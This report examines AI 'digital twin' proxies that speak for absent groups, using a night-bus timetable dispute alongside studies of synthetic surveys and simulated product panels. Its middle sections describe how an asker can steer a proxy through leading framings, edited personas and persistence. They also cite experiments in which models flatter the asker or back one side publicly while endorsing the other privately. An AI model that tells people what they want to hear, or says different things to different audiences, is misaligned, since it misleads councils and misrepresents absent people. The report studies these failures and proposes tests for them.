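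Two survey organisations published larger tests in 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's conclusion that synthetic surveys with digital twins estimate the public mood poorly. The errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults.

Pew has a stake in this because its guidelines, which Deane (2026) set out in *How Pew Research Center is*, rule out using AI to create or model public opinion. It had therefore already chosen the method that its own study favours. Verasight has a more direct stake because it sells surveys of real people. But it also had a good reason to find out whether the cheaper method worked, and its report gives enough detail to judge the attempt.

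Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe four Verasight experiments. For the last, they tried to build the best synthetic poll they could:

1. They drew 1,000 profiles of adult citizens from US Census data, with each person's age, sex, race, education, income and area.
2. The Census doesn't ask about politics, so they used interviews with about 15,000 real people to predict each profile's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits.
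3. They gave each profile to GPT-5.4 and asked how likely that person was to choose each answer to 16 questions.
4. They weighted the results to match the population, as pollsters do with real samples, and compared them with the answers of real respondents.

The synthetic poll's average error was 6.6 percentage points, but the error varied widely by question. The poll was off by 2.1 points on Donald Trump's approval rating and 1.8 on voting intentions for Congress, close to what one would expect from a second real poll of 1,000 people. It was off by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela and 11 on a question about the federal budget. Morris and colleagues point out that the good results came on questions that pollsters have asked thousands of times and that people answer mostly according to party loyalty.

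An earlier Verasight experiment covered 52 questions on health care, education, technology, politics and other subjects, with an average error of 14.5 points. Asking the cleaners about a 4:10 bus is much more like asking these questions than asking about presidential approval. The issue is new and local, and the cleaners have to weigh one inconvenience against another.

Increasing the number of simulated profiles from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the error from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a real poll, a larger sample reduces the error due to chance in who was picked, but 5,000 answers from one model repeat that model's mistakes about the group. A planner who hears that the proxy "surveyed 5,000 cleaners" should give that number no weight.

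Asking the model to reason step by step about each profile cut the error from about 8 points to 6.7. Other changes, such as using newer models or adding current news, didn't reliably improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

### Exaggerated differences and missing ones

Pew and Verasight found subgroup errors in opposite directions. As Smith reported, Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between groups and gave some answers almost unanimously. Verasight's shrank the differences between the parties, with simulated Democrats not leaning left enough and simulated Republicans not leaning right enough. The error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Verasight did not find this drift towards an even split for Black voters, young people or graduates, groups that also lean heavily to one side.

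How the researcher asks for an answer could produce either error. Suppose 70 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats support a policy. If the model has to give one answer per person and always gives the most likely answer for that person's party, it answers yes for every Republican and no for every Democrat. The 30-point gap between the parties becomes 100 points, and each party looks unanimous. That would fit both of Pew's findings.

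Verasight asked for probabilities, so the model could express uncertainty with numbers near 50 percent. If it gives a Democrat a 50 percent chance of saying yes and a Republican a 55 percent chance, the 30-point gap shrinks to five. The made-up political profiles may have added to the problem. Verasight predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, so some profiles may have combined traits that rarely occur together, such as a very conservative Democrat who voted for Trump. A sensible forecaster would also put the chances for such a profile at about even. Giving the same profiles to the same model and changing only the way of asking would show how much of the disagreement comes from asking for probabilities.

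The direction of the models' error also depends on the topic. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, across seven topics including health, work and crime. The models compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. They rarely identified which groups differed most.

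Ratto also compared the models' answers with a simple baseline that gives every group the survey's overall average. This baseline ignores differences between groups, yet it was more accurate than the answers the models gave when prompted with a persona for each group. The models did worst for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

On some questions, the models erased real differences in how easily groups can get services. A night bus is a service, and the cleaners are worth consulting separately because their access to it differs from other people's. But *Necessary for What?* (2026) finds that models preserve differences in people's circumstances while flattening or reversing differences in attitudes, most sharply by religion and ethnic origin. The two results partly conflict, but they at least rule out a simple correction, such as halving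 every gap the proxy reports, because the true gap will sometimes be larger than the proxy's or run in the opposite direction.

Shor and colleagues looked for the source of the stereotypes. They gave 18 language models profiles from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, another large American survey, and asked for each person's views on a range of policies. The models relied heavily on party. They did much worse for people in less common groups, such as Black Republicans, whose party and race are stereotypically associated with different views. Advocates of synthetic samples often recommend using them for such groups because real members are hard to find.

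Shor and colleagues also found that reordering the facts in a prompt, without changing the information or wording, moved some estimates of public opinion by ten points or more. If a prompt that gives the cleaner's age before the job produces 62 percent support for the 3:40, the reverse order might produce 50. No one could tell from the proxy's answers which figure was right.

### Flattening and misportrayal

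Flattening is the easier to measure of the two faults that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson named. If the simulated cleaners' answers vary less than the real cleaners' answers, the ratio of simulated to real standard deviation falls below 1, as it did for nearly every outcome in the Columbia studies.

A proxy can understate disagreement within groups while exaggerating the differences between them. Suppose all the simulated cleaners want to keep the 3:40 bus and all the simulated office workers want to drop it. A council would see a conflict between two blocs, when many real office workers may want a night bus and many real cleaners may drive.

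Misportrayal is harder to detect because an answer can be wrong in many ways, and only some of them come from an outsider's picture of the group. Wang and colleagues therefore compared models' answers with two sets of human answers, one from members of a group and the other from outsiders answering as they imagined a member would. The study covered four models, 16 demographic identities and 3,200 participants. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. The models' answers were also less varied than people's.

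The transport department could easily copy this design by having its planners fill in the questionnaire as they think a cleaner would. If the proxy's answers are closer to the planners' than to the cleaners', the council is hearing the planners' assumptions presented as a cleaner's views. If the planners' guesses are as accurate as the proxy's answers, the city doesn't need the proxy, because a planner can offer those guesses openly as guesses.

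Even when a stereotype is broadly true, a proxy can follow it too closely, a fault related to misportrayal. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) estimates the average view for each kind of profile and checks how closely individual answers follow it. Real people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with this expected view, while the synthetic answers had correlations of 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini), so the simulated people were more typical of their type than the real people were. The synthetic answers correlated only weakly with those of the particular people they stood in for, at 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini).

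These figures also suggest how much models could improve. Predicting the expected view for each profile would give a correlation of about 0.44 with real people, so a model with the same profiles has room to improve on 0.28. Getting well beyond 0.44 would take facts that no model can work out from the profile, such as that the sister of a "woman, 52, cleaner" picks her up on Thursdays.

### A test for the night bus proxy

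The department could design a reasonable test in an afternoon, though running it would take longer. It would choose perhaps 20 questions like the ones the planner intends to ask, and put them to 100 cleaners before anyone sees the proxy's answers. The questions should be new, because a proxy can do well on old ones whose answers were in its training text. Peng and colleagues found that twins showed a strong *default effect* (people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected) in a famous experiment, but not in a new one that tested the same thing.

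The scores would mean little without a baseline. Ratto's overall average is a good one, and so is the model without a persona prompt. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) goes further and compares language models with ordinary statistical methods fitted to real survey answers. If the city already has a transport survey, the average answer of low-paid night workers in it may score better than the proxy, and anyone can check where that average came from.

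Asking the proxy the same questions repeatedly is no substitute for asking people, because its answers may be consistent but wrong. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human samples and 21 synthetic ones. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing their own answers without becoming equally good at reproducing people's. Running the test with the prompt's facts in several orders is still useful, because a large change in the answers would be enough to disqualify the proxy.

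The number of real cleaners limits what the test can detect. With 100 cleaners, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 10 points either way. For a subgroup of 20, say those who change buses twice, it is about 22 points. So the test is weakest for small subgroups, which are also the ones proxies tend to get most wrong. The department could interview more people from these groups, or admit that it doesn't know how well the proxy represents them.

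By this point, the department has asked 100 cleaners 20 questions. If one of those questions was about the 3:40, the department can give the cleaners' answers to the council and doesn't need the proxy. The test is worth running only if the proxy can answer later questions, and Verasight's result is most discouraging on this point. The same system, on the same day, was off by 2 points on one question and nearly 13 on another. The planner can infer little about a twenty-first question from a good average on the first 20 unless the new question closely resembles them.

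A deployer can manage this risk by testing continually. Each time the city surveys cleaners for some other reason, it can have the proxy predict the results beforehand, then publish the predictions with the results. After a few years, the record would show which subjects the proxy had predicted reliably. Until then, its answers on a new subject are suitable for suggesting survey questions, where a wrong guess does little harm.

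### What accuracy would settle

Suppose a future proxy passes all of these tests. It matches the cleaners' average, their disagreements and each cleaner's own view as closely as the cleaners match their own earlier answers when asked again a fortnight later. This would satisfy Salkin's condition that a representative know enough about the group, at least for the subjects tested. Its forecasts would also be very good, and a department could reasonably rely on it to predict how many people would stop using the bus.

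Predicting a group's views accurately would not give the proxy permission to speak for it. If a pollster predicted every vote in an election correctly, the country would still have to hold the election, because people's votes decide the result. Similarly, the council can learn from a forecast that most of the cleaners would accept a bargain, but the cleaners would still have to agree to it themselves.

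Even if a proxy is certain to give the group's answer, it can matter whether the group authorised it to speak. In many cases it matters little, and few cleaners would object to an accurate guess about which colour of timetable is easiest to read. But people can have good reasons not to volunteer what they think, so in a conflict of interest, an unauthorised proxy can do more harm the more accurate it is. For example, 25 of the 100 cleaners could manage with a later bus. A union officer who knew this would probably keep quiet about it until the city had offered to put lights at the stop. An accurate proxy would tell the planner at once, and the cleaners would lose something to bargain with.

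A union officer elected by her members may speak for them even if a machine predicts their answers better than she does. Salkin's conditions require a representative to know enough for the purpose, but not to be the best predictor.

Authorisation can depend on the test results, though. Cleaners deciding whether to let a proxy speak for them need to know how often it would misstate their views, and whose views it would misstate most. Telling them it is 75 percent accurate would mislead them if nobody mentioned that random answers score 63 percent.

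## Keeping the proxy faithful when the asker wants something else

A proxy that did well in a test can still mislead a council, because the test used neutral questions and the person now using the proxy may want a particular answer. Suppose the transport manager has to find savings before the next budget and types, "Please confirm that the night cleaners accept losing the 3:40." But 62 of the 100 cleaners interviewed wanted to keep that bus.

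The manager writes the prompt, pays for the system and can ask again if the first answer is disappointing. This can tilt the system's answers toward what the manager wants. An interpreter hired by one side may also favor that side, but the other side is in the room and can object to a bad translation. The cleaners are at work or asleep, so they can't object when the system misrepresents them.

### How to get a yes out of a proxy

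The simplest way to steer a proxy toward the answer you want is to ask a leading question. Suppose a manager asks a model speaking for a cleaner, "Given that the 3:40 is nearly empty on Sundays, could you manage with a later bus?" The question includes a reason to say yes and none to say no, and it mentions only catching a later bus, which sounds milder than losing the 3:40. Leading questions work on people too, but a real cleaner can judge this one against her years of waiting at the stop. The model has its training text, the deployer's documents and the manager's question, which is the most recent and specific of the three.

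Even a neutral question can get a slanted answer if the conversation reveals what the manager hopes for. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what the person it is talking to seems to want to hear. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust chatbots towards replies that people rate highly, and people often like agreement. Fulay and colleagues connect sycophancy with representation, suggesting that a model that matches a user's beliefs may satisfy a short-term preference but harm the user's long-term interest in accurate information. When a proxy tells the manager what he or she wants to hear, most of the harm falls on the cleaners it speaks for.

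Sycophancy is also harder to notice in a proxy. If a chatbot agrees that the Danube flows through Madrid, the user can look it up. But a simulated cleaner who is happy with a later bus is believable, and 25 of the 100 real cleaners would say much the same.

The manager can also change who is answering. Say the first persona was a woman who takes the 3:40 five nights a week. The manager edits the prompt so that she owns a car and "understands that the city has to balance its budget". Each detail is probably true of some cleaner in the city, so nobody could call the new persona false. But the manager has picked her for her opinion, and the council will assume she is typical.

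An asker can also get the answer they want by persisting. If the simulated cleaner says she needs the 3:40 bus, the manager can reply that it costs too much and keep asking what she would accept instead until she names a time. Chatbots tend to look for compromises, as the simulated militia commander Abdalla did over aid convoys. An unauthorised proxy can't concede anything on the cleaners' behalf, but if it says "ten past four would be all right" on the fifth attempt, that will still look like agreement in a report.

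An asker can misrepresent people by quoting selectively, even when the proxy is perfectly accurate. Suppose the model reproduces the cleaners' disagreement exactly, so that each fresh answer has a 25 percent chance of being "I could manage with a later bus". The chance of getting that answer at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 58 percent after three attempts, 76 percent after five and 94 percent after ten. A manager who copies only that answer onto a slide misreports the cleaners' views, even though the quotation is accurate. The remedy is a log that the manager can't edit and a rule that any quotation must include the number of attempts and a count of the other answers.

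### What experiments show about drift and pressure

When Fulay and colleagues switched from delegate to trustee prompts, the votes on contested policies moved towards the model's default opinion, although nobody had told the models which way to vote. Even with the smaller models, the share of votes that matched the default rose, from 65 to 78 percent with Claude Haiku and from 62 to 73 percent with GPT-4o mini. A manager who asks what would be "best for the cleaners in the long run" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks what the cleaners want. Few people in the audience would think of the first question as leading, because it sounds considerate.

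Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, studied social pressure more directly. They had two agents running on the same model discuss one decision for five rounds, either whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript to a journal. Each agent's role gave it reasons to lean one way. At every turn, the agent first answered privately, having been told that the other would never see the reply, and then made a public statement, which was the only part added to the shared transcript.

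The researchers didn't tell the agents to agree, persuade or win. In some runs, they added background that gave the first agent a reason not to disagree openly, such as a past favour from the other party or an upcoming decision that depended on that party. In other runs, the background strengthened each agent's original position. They tested ten models on three decisions with five kinds of background, repeating each combination five times, for a total of 750 runs.

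With no added background, the first agent took one side in public and the other off the record in 2.8 percent of cases. When disagreement had bad consequences, it did so in 39.9 percent. With background that strengthened the agent's own position, the rate was 0.5 percent, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the increase. In the promotion scenario, one agent said off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", while the evidence for promotion "remains insufficient".

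The models differed enormously. These are the shares of cases in which the first agent's public and private positions disagreed:

| Model | No added background | Past obligation | Future dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92% | 91% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 85% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0% | 37% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Average of all ten models | 3% | 46% | 34% |

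Each model's percentage comes from 75 answers in only 15 debates, so small gaps between models mean little. A low percentage doesn't show that a model held its position, because the measure counts disagreement between public and private answers, and an agent that gave way in both would score zero. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn against treating the off-the-record reply as the model's real belief, since it is a second output written for a different audience.

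The agents' explanations revealed fewer contradictions than their verdicts did. An automated comparison of the explanations without the stated verdicts found outright contradictions in 19 percent of pairs under pressure, up from 2 percent without it. A councillor who read only the polite public paragraph might not guess that the same model, under the same conditions, had also recommended the opposite.

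A careful deployer could accidentally create this pressure in the bus proxy by writing a detailed, realistic persona that mentions that the cleaner's employer has a city contract due for renewal in spring. A real cleaner in that position might well be guarded in front of the transport manager, so a model that plays her well will be guarded too. It would then match what she would say at the meeting but fail to represent what she wants.

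The deployer has to specify the imagined audience as well as the target, because a cleaner might give different answers to the manager, a confidential survey, and a colleague at the bus stop. For a decision about the timetable, the confidential survey is usually the right model, because its purpose is to learn what people think when they can answer honestly without risk. The persona prompt should leave out the employer's contract or state that the answer will have no consequences for the speaker. Even so, the deployer shouldn't use the proxy to find out what cleaners would rather hold back as a bargaining point.

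### Tool, advocate or reporter

When the manager knowingly asks for something that the interviews contradict, how the proxy should respond depends on whom it is supposed to serve. That question has three plausible answers, and better prompts won't settle it.

The proxy could be *the asker's tool*. If asked to confirm that the cleaners accept the cut, it would write, "Yes, we understand the need for savings and accept the change." Tools that do as they are told have a respectable argument behind them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If they chose which instructions to obey by that standard, OpenAI "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A city might similarly object if a software company's product took the cleaners' side in a local budget dispute.

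This argument supports letting the manager use a model to write a speech in favour of the cut, because the manager will give the speech and everyone will know whose opinion it is. The argument doesn't support having the model write the sentence beginning "we", because the audience will attribute that sentence to the cleaners and think they agree with the cut.

The second possibility is *the group's advocate*. This proxy would answer, "No. Night cleaners depend on the 3:40, and the council should keep it." The department has costings, staff and a place on the agenda, so an advocate for the cleaners might balance the discussion, as having a lawyer for each party does in court. But a lawyer has a client who gives instructions, hears the advice and can dismiss the lawyer, whereas nobody has instructed the bus proxy. It would also have to decide which cleaners to represent, since a campaign to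 keep the 3:40 does little for someone who would trade it for lights at the stop. And an advocate leaves out whatever weakens the case, so the council wouldn't hear about the 25 who could manage with a later bus. If the manager noticed the omission, it would be a reason to ignore everything else the proxy said.

Advocacy is much easier to defend when the cleaners' association runs the proxy. The association can tell it what to argue for and what to keep quiet about, and everyone at the meeting knows whom it works for.

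A *reporter* would give both sides an accurate account and do nothing more for either. It would tell the manager something like: "The interviews don't show that. Of 100 cleaners, 62 want to keep the 3:40, 25 could manage with a later bus and 13 have no opinion. Nobody asked them about losing the 3:40 with no replacement." The last sentence is the most useful because without it the manager could count the 25 as accepting the cut, when they had only said they could manage with a later bus.

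Even when the proxy is accurate, the manager keeps a good deal of control by choosing the questions. A truthful proxy that answers only questions about departure times will never mention the unlit stop. A proxy for an absent group therefore needs to volunteer facts that would change how its answer is understood. If six of the 11 complaints about the 3:40 mention the stop, the reply about departure times should mention it too. This gives the model some discretion, which a deployer can limit with a fixed rule, such as requiring every answer to list the concerns cleaners raised most often.

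Reporting is the best default for a proxy that the cleaners haven't authorised. It gives the manager information that will still be true after the meeting, and the model doesn't have to guess the cleaners' strategy. Reporting will sometimes disappoint both sides. A cleaner might prefer that the council never heard about the 25, but a proxy that hid them without instructions would be choosing the cleaners' tactics for them.

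### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

A deployer usually builds a proxy on somebody else's model, which comes with its developer's rules about whose wishes count. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised it around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care.

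Under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should by default approach questions objectively. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. This rules out the most common form of sycophancy, in which the model changes its answer because the manager sounds hopeful.

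However, allowing users to request a perspective leaves a large loophole when the model is acting as a proxy. The manager can type, "Answer as a cleaner who has come to accept the cut." This explicit request has innocent uses, such as rehearsing for a difficult meeting, but it does harm if the manager later reads the reply to the council without the instruction that produced it. The model may have no way of knowing that this will happen. OpenAI also wants models to be truthful about what they know and where they are uncertain, but when a model answers in a persona, it is often unclear whether it is asserting anything.

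Care is the value that comes closest to protecting the cleaners, because it includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. It entitles them to consideration but gives them no power to instruct the model. OpenAI assigns that power through what it calls the chain of command. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranked its own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds an application, then those of the user. Quoted text and documents the model retrieves have "no authority" unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

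Suppose the cleaners' association writes to the department, "Do not speak for us about the 3:40", and someone adds the letter to the proxy's documents. The model receives the letter as quoted text, which has no more authority under the chain of command than a web page. The model can tell the manager about the letter but has no duty to obey it, even though the model is speaking for the cleaners.

The deployer can change this, because a higher-ranking instruction may delegate authority. The developer could write: "Follow the association's standing instructions about what you may say for its members. If a user asks you to depart from them, refuse and quote the instruction." Since developers outrank users, a planner with access only to the chat window couldn't override that. But when the transport department is both deployer and asker, the manager can have the line deleted. The protection works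 only if someone else controls the prompt, such as the association itself or a city office that doesn't answer to the transport department.

Two other parts of the Spec might apply. OpenAI has a red line, which Mowshowitz reports is unchanged, against using its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". Replacing cleaners with a simulation at a public meeting arguably does this on a small scale. But the same sentence in the 2025 version covers manipulation and "targeted or scaled exclusion", which suggests that OpenAI has larger abuses in mind than excluding cleaners from a meeting about a bus timetable. The Spec also instructs models to control and communicate the side effects of their actions, and a council mistaking a simulation for consent would be a serious side effect. In the October version, OpenAI moved this principle from the root level, which nobody can override, to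 the user level. The change may make little practical difference, given what users could already do, but it lets the manager, who is the user here, override the principle.

The new OpenAI Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise considerations that could change a user's mind, but its guess about what the user will eventually decide doesn't count as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI wrote this to protect users, but it would also make a good rule for proxies if OpenAI extended it to the people they represent. A cleaner who isn't in the room needs this protection more than a user does, because the user can at least reply that the prediction is wrong.

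*Claude's Constitution* is the equivalent document for Claude, and Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for the model. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. A person of good character would refuse to confirm something untrue about absent colleagues, and a model trained on that ideal might do the same. It is harder to predict how such a model would handle the milder requests, such as playing a cleaner who owns a car.

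Anthropic also has a ranking, which a critique in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes as a hierarchy of "principals" with Anthropic holding ultimate authority. The critique calls the implications for developers and end users "thinly specified". The cleaners are neither developers nor end users of the bus proxy, and they don't become principals when Claude answers as one of them. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so a deployer needs to check which kind it is using.

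Neither ranking includes the person a model speaks *as*. If the manager's wishes conflict with the cleaners' recorded views, the cleaners can hope for the consideration that the developers want a model to give anyone its work affects. But speaking for people can harm them in a particular way, because others may hold them to words they never said. To cover this, the developers could add that a model speaking for identifiable real people should not attribute agreement to them without evidence, whatever perspective the user has requested.

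A written rule would still not guarantee the behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution's ideals. A city that wants to know whether its proxy gives way to the manager has to measure the proxy's behaviour.

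### Measuring the swing

The department can ask the same question under two opposite leading framings and compare the answers. The two versions should differ only in what the asker seems to want. Each simulated cleaner answers each version in a new conversation, so the first answer can't affect the second. The *framing swing* is the difference between the two results.

A swing means little by itself, because people also respond to framing. The department therefore puts one version to a random half of the 100 real cleaners and the other version to the rest. The results might look like this:

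| Framing | Simulated cleaners who want to keep the 3:40 | Real cleaners who want to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| "The department hopes to keep the 3:40. Do you want to keep it?" | 80% | 67% |
| "The department hopes to drop the 3:40. Do you want to keep it?" | 30% | 57% |
| Swing | 50 points | 10 points |

The real cleaners shift their answers slightly toward what the department wants, perhaps out of politeness, and the proxy shifts five times as far. Most real cleaners want the bus under either framing, but the manager can get a majority for or against it from the proxy by changing the framing.

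With 50 cleaners in each half, the margin of error on the human swing is about 19 points either way. The true figure could be anything from roughly zero to 29 points, which is still well below the proxy's 50. If the proxy's swing had been 25, a test of this size couldn't have shown that it was more suggestible than the people it speaks for.

The average of the proxy's two results, 55 percent, may not be the unbiased answer, because the two framings may not shift the result equally. The department can measure each shift against a neutral version of the question that mentions no hope. If the neutral version gives 75 percent, then a manager's hope of keeping the bus shifts the result by only five points, while a hope of dropping it shifts the result by 45. The department should also run two versions that differ only in the order of the facts. Shor and colleagues found that reordering alone can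 move an estimate, so if framing moves it no more than reordering does, the change may have nothing to do with pleasing the asker.

Framings that add facts need separate treatment. Hearing that "the 3:40 is nearly empty on Sundays" might change a sensible cleaner's mind, so a proxy that ignored it would imitate cleaners poorly. For these questions, the proxy's answers should shift about as much as the cleaners' own.

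The same design works for other kinds of pressure. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues recommend testing agents under different audiences, roles, histories and expectations of future dependence. The department could tell the proxy in one run that only the cleaners' union will read the answer, and in another that the transport manager will. It could also challenge each answer three times with "Are you sure?" and count how many simulated cleaners give up the 3:40 without hearing a new argument. Whoever runs the test should vary the wording and keep some versions secret, since a developer who knows the exact phrases can make a proxy resist only those.

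Passing the check shows only that the asker's wishes have little effect on the proxy's answers. A program that always printed "keep the 3:40" would have a swing of zero and still give the wrong answer for 38 out of 100 cleaners. The department should run the check alongside the comparison with real answers, and repeat it whenever someone changes the model or the persona prompt.

If the proxy fails, the department can remove the manager's free-text box. A few cleaners and the planner could agree on a fixed list of questions, and the system could ask each one under both framings and print both results. The council would then read that between 30 and 80 percent of simulated cleaners want to keep the 3:40. Because that range is so wide, a councillor would probably suggest phoning some real cleaners.

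## Deciding which product and campaign decisions a proxy may inform

Companies and political parties consult most AI proxies in private, and the people represented meet the result months later as a product or a campaign leaflet. In 2023 a startup called Synthetic Users offered user research "without the users", as Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) recount in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*. Proxies are appealing because recruiting real people costs money and takes weeks, and most people don't reply. Morris and colleagues estimate that only 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts.

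A firm can use a proxy to suggest questions and ideas, which real people then judge. It can have the proxy rank options and show real people only the top ones. Or it can stop asking people altogether. Some promoters of the technology expect this. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's website, quotes a prediction from 2024 that traditional polls would be gone by the next general election. A bad suggestion does little damage because someone will notice it, but when the proxy replaces people, its mistakes affect the decision before anyone can catch them.

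### Ranking products: the Colgate-Palmolive study

The strongest case for ranking comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, so they have an interest in the method succeeding. In each of their 57 earlier surveys, 150 to 400 Americans had seen an idea for a personal-care product and said, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy it. The researchers showed the same ideas to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a persona prompt based on each respondent's age, income and other details.

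Asked for a number, the models nearly always said 3, while most people said 4 or 5. So the researchers let the models answer in words and converted the words into ratings:

1. The simulated shopper writes a short reply, such as "I'd probably buy it."
2. A second program turns the reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
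3. The program measures how close the reply is to five reference statements, one for each rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
4. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and scales the results to add up to 100 percent.

With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference statement | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
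| After subtracting the lowest | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Share of the answer | 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 25% |

The reply counts as partly a 3, mostly a 4 and partly a 5, for an average of 3.95. Splitting it across ratings keeps some of the vagueness of "probably", which a single rating would lose.

The study's headline figure of 90 percent measures how well the simulated panel reproduced the order of the products. Maier and colleagues randomly split the people in each survey into two halves, 2,000 times, and measured the correlation between the halves' average ratings across the 57 products. The same correlation between one human half and a simulated panel was 90 percent as high.

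The plain correlation between simulated and human averages was 0.72. If the averages follow a bell curve, the panel would put about 76 out of 100 pairs of products in the same order as people did, compared with 50 by guessing. The 90 percent score doesn't mean that the panel was right about 90 percent of shoppers or products. The score can also exceed 100 percent, because chance differences between respondents lower the agreement between two halves of the human sample. If the halves correlated at 0.8, a forecast that matched every product's true average would correlate with either half at about 0.89 and score 112 percent.

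The simulated panel still did well, scoring 88 percent, compared with 65 percent for a conventional statistical model trained on half of the surveys and tested on the rest. But the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they say they don't know how well the statements would work on others. They also think the method works for oral care because people discuss it so much online. The models reproduced differences by age and income fairly well, but did not consistently reproduce those by gender, region or ethnicity.

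### A panel that looked right and ranked badly

In one experiment, Maier and colleagues left the demographic details out of the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Averaged over all their sets of reference statements, the results were:

| Simulated panel | Match with the spread of human ratings (1 is perfect) | Score for ranking products |
|---|---|---|
| With demographic details | 0.80 | 91% |
| Without them | 0.91 | 16% |

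The panel without details produced the more realistic ratings, with fours and fives that looked just like the human ones. But it gave them to nearly everything, and its correlation with the human averages fell to 0.14. At that level, it would order about 55 pairs in 100 correctly, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. Even with the best set of reference statements, it scored only 50 percent.

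A company choosing between products needs a panel whose answers distinguish them, and a manager who checked only the spread of answers would have picked the panel that was useless for this.

Both panels were also meant to match what people said, and nobody in the surveys bought anything. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5. If people bought products at the rate this suggests, almost every launch would be a hit. Survey respondents spend nothing when they answer "definitely", whereas shoppers have to choose the new toothpaste over their old one and fit it into the week's budget. A panel that copied the surveys perfectly would copy this optimism too, and only a comparison with sales could reveal it.

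Maier and colleagues suggest that companies screen ideas with simulated shoppers and save human panels for the most promising ones. That is sensible for products like toothpaste, but it hides some errors. The human panel will catch ideas that the simulation wrongly approved, but it never sees the ones that were wrongly rejected. The company can catch some of these by including a few randomly chosen rejected ideas in each human test.

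Ranking ideas by average appeal can also rule out products that a minority needs, and better models wouldn't fix this. A toothpaste cap that people with arthritis can open may leave everyone else indifferent, so it will score below a new mint flavour, and the people who needed it won't know it was ever considered.

### Coffee drinkers who all drink coffee

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, got much worse results with simulated consumers. Morris and Leff (2025), in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, compared answers from 1,519 American adults with answers from personas run on GPT-5. On questions about coffee, the simulated percentages were off by 19.8 points on average. In the survey, 56 percent of people drank coffee at least daily and 17 percent never did, while the simulated figures were 91 percent and zero.

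Morris and Leff also invented six autumn drinks for Starbucks and asked which one people would most like to buy. Real people were split, with four drinks each getting between 18 and 21 percent. Among the simulated customers, 66 percent picked "Autumn Ember", a pumpkin latte with a toasted marshmallow topping. Picking the wrong winner in a near tie is forgivable, but a company that saw 66 percent would expect a major hit.

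Adding each person's real coffee habits to the prompt cut the error on the drinks from 18 points to 11, and the error on a question about Starbucks' prices from 20 points to 9. The company has to survey its customers first to get this big improvement.

These findings conflict with the Colgate study less than they seem to. Morris and Leff made the model choose from listed answers, much like the direct method that had also failed for Maier and colleagues. They also asked for percentages, which are harder to get right than a ranking. The evidence here doesn't show that free-text answers would have fixed the coffee study, but its errors may come partly from how Morris and Leff asked the questions. On present evidence, a company has some reason to trust a well-tested panel to rank similar products, but very little reason to trust its estimate of a market's size.

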